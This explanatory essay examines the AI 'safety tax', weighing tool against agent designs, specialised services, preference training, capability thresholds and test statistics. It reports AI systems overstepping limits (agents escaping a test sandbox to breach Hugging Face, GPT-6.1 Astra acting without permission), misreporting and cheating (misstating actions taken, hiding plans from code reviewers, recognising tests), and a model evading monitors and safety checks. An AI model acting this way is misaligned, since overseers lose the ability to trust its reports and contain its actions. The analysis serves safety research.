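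Karnofsky wanted people to be able to correct mistakes before they became disasters. According to *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent if someone switched on a very powerful agent with a supposedly Friendly goal, even after 100 highly qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He thought complex plans usually fail without feedback, and the user of a tool gets feedback on every plan before anything happens.

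Karnofsky also answered the objection that somebody would build agents anyway to gain power. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do that would hardly slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. This is a fair point against the Singularity Institute, but in making it he concedes that tools might lose a race. In the two-developer example, his security measures would be a penalty.

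The Institute admitted in a reply to Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that it had not dealt with the tool argument clearly in writing. *Tools want to become agents* later objected that when someone asks a tool for the best plan within their means, those means include the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to put the AI in charge of carrying it out. One commenter on Karnofsky's post imagined a program that asks its user to press Enter for world peace, suggesting that a user's approval adds little if the user can't judge the plan.

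A tool can also earn reward by influencing the world through its answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system rewarded for predicting share prices accurately. If it announces that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, and investors trust it, the company may go bankrupt and make the prediction correct. One remedy is to reward the system only for predicting what would have happened if nobody had read its answer. A developer could do this by hiding some answers at random and scoring only those, though customers can't use the hidden answers, which is a small safety tax.

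### What approval costs

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs would be both less useful and less intelligent than agent AIs. His first argument was that people slow a system down. If a person accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast.

The same reasoning shows how the safety tax changes as AI gets faster. Let the AI take a minutes to do a task and a person take h minutes to review it. An agent finishes in a minutes and a tool in a + h. Counting only time, the tax is

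h / (a + h).

| AI's working time | Human review | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 14% |
| 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 63% |
| 36 seconds | 10 minutes | 94% |

Review accounts for almost all of the delay in the last row, although the reviewer is no slower than in the first. A developer can cut the tax by reviewing fewer actions. With a six-minute task, reviewing one action in twenty lowers the tax from 63 to about 8 per cent, but the system then acts as an agent for the other nineteen.

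Human approval can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a program. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, while later players chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, Branwen writes, victories increasingly came from human errors that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as a misclick. Human players now mostly prepare openings. But a bad move in chess loses only one game, whereas a reviewer who slightly worsens most decisions may still be worth having if she occasionally stops a catastrophe.

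Branwen's second argument is that acting helps a system learn. Suppose a researcher wants to find the temperature at which a material fails, from 1,024 possible values, and each test shows only whether it fails above or below the chosen temperature. A system that picks each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and needs 10 tests. If someone has to choose all the tests in advance, they need 1,023 to guarantee an answer. Karnofsky's tool could propose each test and wait for approval, which would mean 10 approvals here. Waiting for approval would be unworkable for a program that makes millions of such choices during training.

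He also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof doesn't show how much danger comes with the extra performance. It also compares the best possible systems, whereas a company with a fixed budget may get more from a simpler one.

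The economic half of his argument has held up better than the other. Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, which is about as passive as learning can be, but developers have since turned them into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

### Services in place of a general agent

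Drexler thought that AI could avoid the safety tax, much as he had hoped the nanofactory would. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed replacing the all-purpose AI agent with a collection of specialised systems called comprehensive AI services. One service might translate, another design circuits and a third check the designs. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could take on any task without any single system doing everything.

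Drexler argued that combining specialised components could provide fully general abilities without sacrificing efficiency. He reasoned that people value AI for the particular tasks it does, and no single task requires every possible skill. Engineers already build complicated products from separately tested components, and they can replace a component or have one system check another's work. He expected competition to favour narrow components, because a well-optimised component uses no resources on anything outside its task, such as planning to take over the world.

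The claim about wasted effort is plausible for a finished product but much less so for training, since pretraining may also teach a translation model to program. Hacker-Opus is another reason for doubt, because it attacked what it took to be an outside company's systems even though its goals seemed to be bounded in the way Drexler wanted.

Drexler listed several ways his plan could go wrong. Services could help criminals, or unintentionally combine into something that behaves like an agent. Someone could also use them to build the kind of agent they were meant to replace. He thought people would probably build AGI unless others actively prevented it, since many want to build it for its own sake. He also saw no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, so an inspector certifying a set of services as harmless would have no clear standard to apply.

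The report also missed how developers would come to build services. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later by a reader who still accepted many parts of the report, criticizes it for neglecting foundation models, which developers pretrain once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report had left this reader picturing a separate model trained from scratch for each task. If a translation service and a coding service are both thin layers over the same general model, dividing the work between them restricts what each service does but doesn't make the underlying model less general.

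### Ten thousand small models

Drexler returned to the subject in June 2025 with *Orchestrating Intelligence*. He admitted that he had no idea in 2019 how strong and general language models would become. He still expected specialised systems to surpass single large models, and he now supported this view with an argument about cost.

The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens it learns from. Developers get the best results when they increase both in the same proportion, so a model with ten times as many weights needs ten times as much data and about a hundred times as much computing. With the computing needed to train one model with 500 billion weights, a developer could train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each. The 10,000 models would have 50 trillion weights in total, a hundred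 times as many as the large model, and each would need far less computing to run.

However, the small models can't use all that capacity for their specialities, because each needs some common knowledge of language and reasoning. If this takes up 4 billion of the 5 billion weights, the 10,000 models have 10 trillion left between them, which is 20 times the size of the large model rather than 100. If it takes more than 5 billion, the scheme fails at that size. Drexler would keep some large models to understand requests and pass work to the small ones, which reduces the problem. He also acknowledges that specialisation takes human work. Somebody has to decide where it makes sense, collect the data and judge the results, and people who know a field such as cardiology rarely know how to train models. He thinks AI assistants are removing that obstacle.

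In this scheme "generality itself becomes a specialty", but the system would still need a general model at the centre. Drexler warns that a model with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources. The scheme would improve safety by letting people monitor the messages between components, limit the information available to the central model and replace a component that misbehaves. These controls are useful, but most are add-on safety measures.

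He goes further in his later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he compares a well-run AI system to the organisations that send spacecraft to the Moon. Competing models would draft plans, people would choose among the plans with advice from other models, specialised systems would carry out limited tasks on limited budgets, and monitors would look for problems. He argues that no large project needs an agent freely pursuing an open-ended goal, though he accepts that people may build one. He is mainly describing how people could arrange AI if they wanted to. Whether a company that did so would keep up with one that didn't depends on the size of the tax, which has to be measured.

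### Two results from programming contests

OpenAI has published one comparison that people sometimes cite against specialised systems. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students, with six problems worth a total of 600 points. OpenAI entered in 2024 with o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with additional training in programming. Using a strategy engineers had devised for the contest, the system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, and applied hand-written rules to decide which to submit.

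Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a newer OpenAI model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions, using only 1,000 candidates per problem and none of the hand-built strategy. o3 had learned some similar tricks in training, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a fast one.

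This is good evidence that a hand-built strategy can become obsolete quickly, and it gives some support to Branwen's view that systems do better when they choose how to use their own computing. But it doesn't measure how much performance is lost by making a system less general, because the newer model had also received more reinforcement learning, and o1-ioi was itself a general language model with extra training. A proper test would give two developers the same data and computing and require only one of them to make its system less general.

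A later result suggests, by contrast, that hand-built methods can still make up for a weaker model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest procedure much like OpenAI's, built around the openly available model gpt-oss-120b. The procedure generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from them in turn. With this help the model reached the gold medal standard at the 2025 contest, the first open-weight model to do so. But gpt-oss-120b is itself general, so both results concern how much engineering to put around a general model, and neither shows what a developer would lose by not having one.

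### Where specialists win

The clearest success for a narrow system is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 it won the field's blind prediction contest by a wide margin, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold can't hold a conversation or break into a computer. There is no safety tax for this job, because a biologist who wants a protein's shape loses nothing by using AlphaFold instead of a chatbot.

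Specialised models are often small as well. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler notes that in 2025 the strongest models for vision and speech recognition had at most about 2 billion weights and those for controlling robots had about 0.1 billion, while the strongest language models had hundreds of billions or more. He also mentions ether0, a model with 24 billion weights that does very well on chemistry tasks.

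Specialisation is relatively easy in these fields because the task is stable and answers are simple to score. AlphaFold's developers could also draw on a public archive of protein structures that other scientists had spent decades determining. An office assistant's tasks, by contrast, vary from hour to hour, and much of its value comes from handling requests that its developer never anticipated.

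Supporters of specialisation think it can be applied much more widely. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) compares using one model for everything to asking a general practitioner to perform brain surgery. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence isn't meaningfully general, and that an AI can be extremely useful without being general. Both are position papers, and the surgical comparison can also support generality, since a neurosurgeon goes through school and general medical training before specialising and still knows most of what she learned there.

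The same is true of many specialist models. For example, ether0 is a general-purpose language model that its developers trained further on chemistry. A model made this way may be cheap to run and excellent at its job, but it can keep much of what it learned in pretraining, including anything dangerous. This is the cheapest way to get a specialist, but it gives up much of the safety that would be the reason to want one. A developer who wants that safety has to train the model narrowly from the start, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold, or filter the training data.

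The penalty for restricting a general model may still be small when the developer removes only one subject. It was modest for Shilov and colleagues' biology compartment, for example. No comparable measurement exists for removing hacking from a model that people buy to write software, but the overlap between the two skills suggests the penalty would be much larger.

### Closing the gates

The physicist Anthony Aguirre accepts that companies won't give up generality and autonomy on their own. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he revised in March 2025, Aguirre (2023) asks governments to stop them from building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. According to the essay's website, this combination makes systems highly risky, and nobody should build such a system until its developers can guarantee that it is secure.

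This still allows many kinds of AI system. AlphaFold is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous, a self-driving car is autonomous in one narrow setting, and a chatbot that only answers questions is general but not autonomous. The proposal resembles the advice on replicators, where a designer could prevent runaway copying by removing any one of three things. The comparison is weaker for autonomy, because a short program could restore it to a chatbot or to Bengio's Scientist AI, while a replicator's missing blueprint is much harder to restore.

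Aguirre would keep AI's general ability at about human level through hard global limits, which he says would need less international cooperation than people might expect. He wants companies to keep building tools for medicine, research and consumer products, and would let people decide later to go further if they had strong guarantees of safety. His limits correspond to the penalty in the two-developer example, applied to every developer in every country, and would still have to be enforced, like the ban on foraging replicators.

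If many small models working together can match a large one, as Drexler's work suggests, developers can avoid most of the tax that Aguirre's critics worry about. But limits on AI would also be harder to enforce, since dangerous abilities would no longer require a huge training run in a conspicuous data centre. Drexler himself expects restrictions on computing power to become less effective, and he thinks using AI to strengthen security is more promising than trying to constrain its development.

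### Pledges and pauses

Anthropic's 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy shows how competition affects a voluntary restriction. The policy sets the company's rules for handling dangerous AI abilities, and it had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A new version that took effect on 24 February dropped the pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) and *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

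The exception follows the logic of the two-developer table. A company with a long lead, unlike one in a close race, can stop for a while without ending up with the 3 in that table. But every developer is most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the revised policy calls for a pause only when that temptation is weakest.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work later in the year. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped part of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI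 shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

These decisions are some evidence that companies will accept a large safety tax, but weaker evidence than they may look. How far a pause sets a developer back depends on how fast the field is moving. At the rate of progress in security tasks that AISI estimated in February 2026, the longest tasks a developer's model can manage are about 7 per cent shorter if the developer is two weeks behind, and 83 per cent shorter if it is a year behind. The two companies' summer pauses were short, and each followed trouble that the company could no longer ignore. The pauses also gave the developers time to repair safeguards without making any model less general.

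In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate globally. His proposal is closer to the repeated version of the two-developer example. Evaluators who report what they see could let each company check that its rivals are keeping a promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment. Neither company has yet promised to restrict what its models can do.

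## How well do safety training and testing replace safety by design?

AI companies compete to sell general models, so they mostly try to change how a model behaves rather than limit what it can do. They train it to refuse harmful requests and stay within its instructions, which is a form of post-hoc alignment, and then test how well the training worked. The tests are either dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what harm a model could do, or alignment evaluations, which measure how it tends to behave.

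### Turning choices into a score

A freshly pretrained language model continues whatever text it receives. If asked for a fraudulent email, it may well write one. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers, but they can't write an example for every request or a formula for what makes an answer good. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, though, so the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one.

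A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. If answers A and B get the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

The reward model predicts a 50 per cent chance that a person will choose answer A over answer B if their scores are equal, and about 88 per cent if A leads by 2 points. Gradient descent adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The model can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

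In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The model in training gives that answer with probability π(y | x), and the original model would have given it with probability π₀(y | x). Training rewards the model for answers that people would probably like and penalizes it for drifting from what the original model would have written. β sets the strength of the penalty.

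Developers need the penalty because the reward model is also trained and makes mistakes. Without the penalty, training would push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, such as long or flattering ones. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. This method makes the same trade-off between fitting the preferences and staying close to the original model.

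An invented example shows what the formula does to an unwanted answer. Someone asks how to get into a neighbour's email account. The original model helps 90 per cent of the time and refuses 10 per cent, and the reward model scores helping at 0 and refusing at 2. The best solution multiplies each original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 0.5, the factor for refusing is about 55, and the trained model helps 14 per cent of the time. With β at 0.25, the factor is nearly 3,000, and the model helps 0.3 per cent of the time.

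No finite score reduces that probability to zero, so any answer the original model could give is still possible, and an unusual prompt may make it more likely again. The training has made the answer rare on prompts like these, but the information about email accounts is still in the model's weights.

### Written rules and reasons

A constitution, in this field, is a document that sets out in ordinary language how a model should behave. People can at least read its principles and argue about them, whereas nobody can read a million comparisons and say what rule they imply. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model criticises its own answers against such principles, rewrites the answers and learns from the improved versions. A model also does much of the comparing, with a principle to guide each choice.

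OpenAI has trained models to reason about safety rules before they answer. A model first receives the relevant rules in its prompt and writes out how they apply to a request. Another model discards the poor attempts. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rest, with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall them. A model that has learned reasons may handle unanticipated requests better. Anthropic's experience with the blackmail scenarios, where explanations worked better than demonstrations, also suggests this.

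A constitution is a little like an engineer's specification, but nobody verifies the model's weights against it. Developers use it to produce examples and scores, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to fit them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on tests that a developer publishes with a new model, shows how far a model's behavior can diverge from its constitution. Mythos 5.1 endorsed its constitution slightly more than Mythos 5 did, but it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It also more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low.

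### One model, two products

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted people and organisations. The two products have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards around them.

To keep people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking, a probe (a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity) screens all traffic for anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the conversations the probe flags, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block them. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead. These classifiers fired consistently in Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

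Handing the request to a weaker model resembles substitution in chemical engineering. But the handover happens only if a classifier flags the request, so it is an active guard, like the dead man's switch on a lawn mower. Anthropic considers jailbreaks (prompts that get past the safeguards) extremely difficult but possible. It also accepts that the guard will block some harmless work, because it chose a wide safety margin while it improves the classifiers.

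Unlike leaving knowledge out of the training data, the arrangement lets a vaccine laboratory and the general public share one model, and Anthropic can tighten or loosen the guard without any retraining. But every copy of the weights carries the hazard, as Anthropic's own testing shows. Refusals would have lowered the scores on many of its tests for biological weapons risk, so its testers used an earlier version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. That version still declined occasional requests, but otherwise its abilities could be measured.

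### Ten failures and ten fixes

Training works well on misbehaviour that developers can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study from an Anthropic fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do this kind of training by themselves. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, they picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion weights, that clearly had the problem.

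Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The score on each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the tests by taking the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent could not win by fixing only one symptom. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60 per cent.

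All ten failures became less common. The gains carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the people worked on. For deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The agents could learn from their failures, while the people could not revise their ideas, and the best of roughly 150 noisy scores will look better than it is.

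In a test on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself that had received only part of its safety training. It raised the model's score in a simulated audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples, whereas Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat.

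It is less certain that the fixes left the models' other abilities intact. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues counted this as a pass because the drops were within the margin of error, but with only 200 test prompts, the margin was so wide that almost any drop smaller than 11 to 13 points would have passed. They acknowledge that the check rules out only a collapse. They also didn't test whether the good behaviour would survive a long period of further reinforcement learning, which commercial models usually get.

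The agents also cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they only retrained the same model in the hope of a lucky score, and in a few they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed their code. None of the cheating produced a winning method. But every fix in the study depended on somebody having already named the failure and built a test for it, which is impossible for a failure nobody has thought of. When agents trained against a single test instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise.

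### Thresholds and judgements

Companies use capability thresholds to connect test results with decisions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* itself requires adequate safeguards before a High model is released and while a Critical model is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can overrule them, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders.

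Other developers have similar policies. METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The features they share include conditions for halting work, an intention to bring out a model's full abilities in tests, and set times for testing, such as during training and before and after deployment.

Deciding whether a model has reached Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons takes a lot of judgement. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can stand in for the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. As a precaution, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having passed CB-1, but judged that it had not passed CB-2.

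The evidence on CB-2 was mixed. Biologists who tried to misuse the model gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for helpfulness, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Of three chemists, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it zero. In a separate exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of specialists, and a team of generalists got the highest mark for innovation, so the model seems to have replaced some scarce expertise. But specialists noticed technical problems that the model had missed, and other testers found that some of its doses and yields were guesses. Anthropic cited the model's weak original ideas and mistakes that only experts would catch, and said it was somewhat uncertain about its conclusion.

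That may well be the right conclusion. But while an inspector can check that a vessel rated for 200 pounds per square inch will hold 120, nobody can do a similar calculation to find out whether a model is as good as a rare expert. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic no longer runs several automated tests of AI research skill because recent models had passed the best human scores.

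Outside testers offer some protection against a company's wish to see its product pass. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR had access to the model for ten business days, along with its scores on 212 tests, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR agreed with Anthropic that the model was probably unable to automate advanced AI research projects lasting several weeks. But METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, and said it had not checked whether the company was complying with its own thresholds. Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the system card.

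### How much a clean test proves

Even a perfect test record permits a surprising number of failures. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of occasions, independently each time. The chance that it gets through 3,000 trials without a failure is (1 − p)^3000. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 1 / 1,000.

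A tester who runs about 3,000 trials without a failure can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails at most about once in 1,000 uses. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that rate allows about 100,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that it fails no more than once a day, the tester would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

Most failures would be trivial, and the true rate might be far below the limit. But when Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic thinks the model was only trying to finish the user's task. A rate just under 0.01 per cent would mean nearly 10,000 cases in 100 million uses.

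The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. The tests might consist of short conversations, while 1 per cent of real use consists of jobs that run for days. If the model misbehaves in one in ten of those jobs but never in a conversation, its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, yet testing the model in a million more conversations would reveal no failures. Similarly, the GPT-4o model that gave dangerous answers about fishing trips but not about road trips would have passed a test made up only of questions about road trips.

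OpenAI ran into this problem with a model designed to work for long periods. After the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, OpenAI paused its use inside the company and built new tests from those failures. OpenAI concluded that a useful evaluation has to match the kinds of task a model will be given in real use and how long they last. The new tests led to better behaviour in real use, which is encouraging, but OpenAI had to see the failures before it could build them.

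### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models, reported that models can sometimes recognise an evaluation and may behave better when they do. A clean test record is then weak evidence of how a model behaves when nobody is testing it.

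If a model recognises 2,400 of the 3,000 trials as tests and behaves well for that reason, only the other 600 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, or up to 500,000 failures in 100 million uses. In practice the tester is worse off, because she may not know which 600 trials to count.

Designed systems can also cheat on tests. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. But Volkswagen's engineers had written that software deliberately, so investigators could find it and the company could replace it. Nobody writes test recognition into a language model. It presumably comes from the same general skill at interpreting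 situations that makes the model useful, and it would be hard to remove for the same reasons that hacking is.

Developers can at least avoid making models more likely to notice tests. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that had this effect. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI published guidelines in September 2026 advising developers to track how often a model recognises an evaluation and to set levels that would block further work. Tracking is a sensible precaution, but it depends on the recognition being visible, for instance in the model's written reasoning.

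### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious public failure of 2026 happened during a test. In July, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of several models, with some of their safeguards reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face. A highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents used a secret message board to coordinate the attack.

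OpenAI could have anticipated the Hugging Face breach. The behaviour first emerged in its research environment in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news story on the company's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments, and failed to act on them. OpenAI concluded that its alignment training had failed as much as its security.

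OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the guards on the company's public products would have detected the attack. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system, which raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. If these claims are right, better add-on safety could have stopped the attack. But OpenAI ran the replay on its own system after it knew what had happened, which is much easier than catching something new. Outside analysts from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote 91 pages on the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded most of the period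 in which the company missed the signs.

A similar accident happened earlier at Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test for which its operators had disabled some of the protective systems. Dangerous-capability evaluations have a similar weakness, because testers reduce a model's safeguards and encourage it to behave as dangerously as it can to find out what it can do. The test itself can therefore expose outsiders to the hazard, which would be smaller with an inherently safe design.

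Anthropic also found that its models had broken into real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it could not identify a single cause. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise deliberately set up so that no permitted action can solve it. The exercise tests whether a model will go after something forbidden. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

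### A release that failed its tests

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, after internal tests revealed safety problems. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less honest about which actions it had and hadn't taken. Jain said it had also become worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

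Tests find these faults easily. A model can tell a user that a job is finished when it isn't during any ordinary task, so a few thousand trials will turn up plenty of cases, and OpenAI could compare the results with those of the previous model. A test suite that is good at catching common faults can still be nearly useless for predicting an event like the July attack, in which many agents worked together for days with their safeguards reduced.

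The company also responded differently to its evidence in the two episodes, carrying on despite warning signs before July but cancelling a product after poor test results in September. Testing protects people only if someone is prepared to act on the results. OpenAI gave up fairly little by acting this time, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company expected to reuse the underlying model for later versions. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

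There is also no agreed pass mark. Anthropic's audit found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 on misaligned behaviour overall, and Anthropic released it. That may have been reasonable, because the regression was small and Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests aren't comparable. But outsiders can't tell whether Mythos 5.1 would have passed at OpenAI, or GPT-6.1 Astra at Anthropic.

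### Making the case before the training run

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases as well as tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to these industries and examines its use for frontier AI, the most capable models. For a language model, the argument might be that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. Anthropic has sketched such arguments and thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably out of reach. It would accept a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of disaster.

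Anthropic's risk reports already work somewhat like this, and they show how such an argument changes as models improve. One of their claims is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Mythos 5.1 weakened the evidence for this. In a test where a model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded up to 22 per cent of the time, a record for Anthropic's models. Anthropic replied that it had upgraded the monitor since its earlier assessment, so its oversight was no easier to undermine than before. That answer is fair as far as it goes, but part of the argument now depends on how well the monitor works rather than on what the model can't do.

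On 29 September 2026 OpenAI asked for this kind of reasoning before and during the training of its most advanced models. Its guidelines for reinforcement learning cover training, containment and monitoring. Developers should check for tasks that reward cheating, attack their own test environments to find gaps, keep records that nobody can alter, and have a system that can halt a run automatically. Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, have to approve the run, and staff should put any dissent in writing. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

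thezvi thought that carrying out all of this would put the industry miles ahead of where it was, but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about relying on a list of known dangers. He also wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a guard stopped it, which seems right, since an attempt reveals as much about the model as a success does. *Safety cases for frontier AI* had raised a more basic difficulty two years before. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous abilities, and that developers and regulators would need trained staff to review the arguments.

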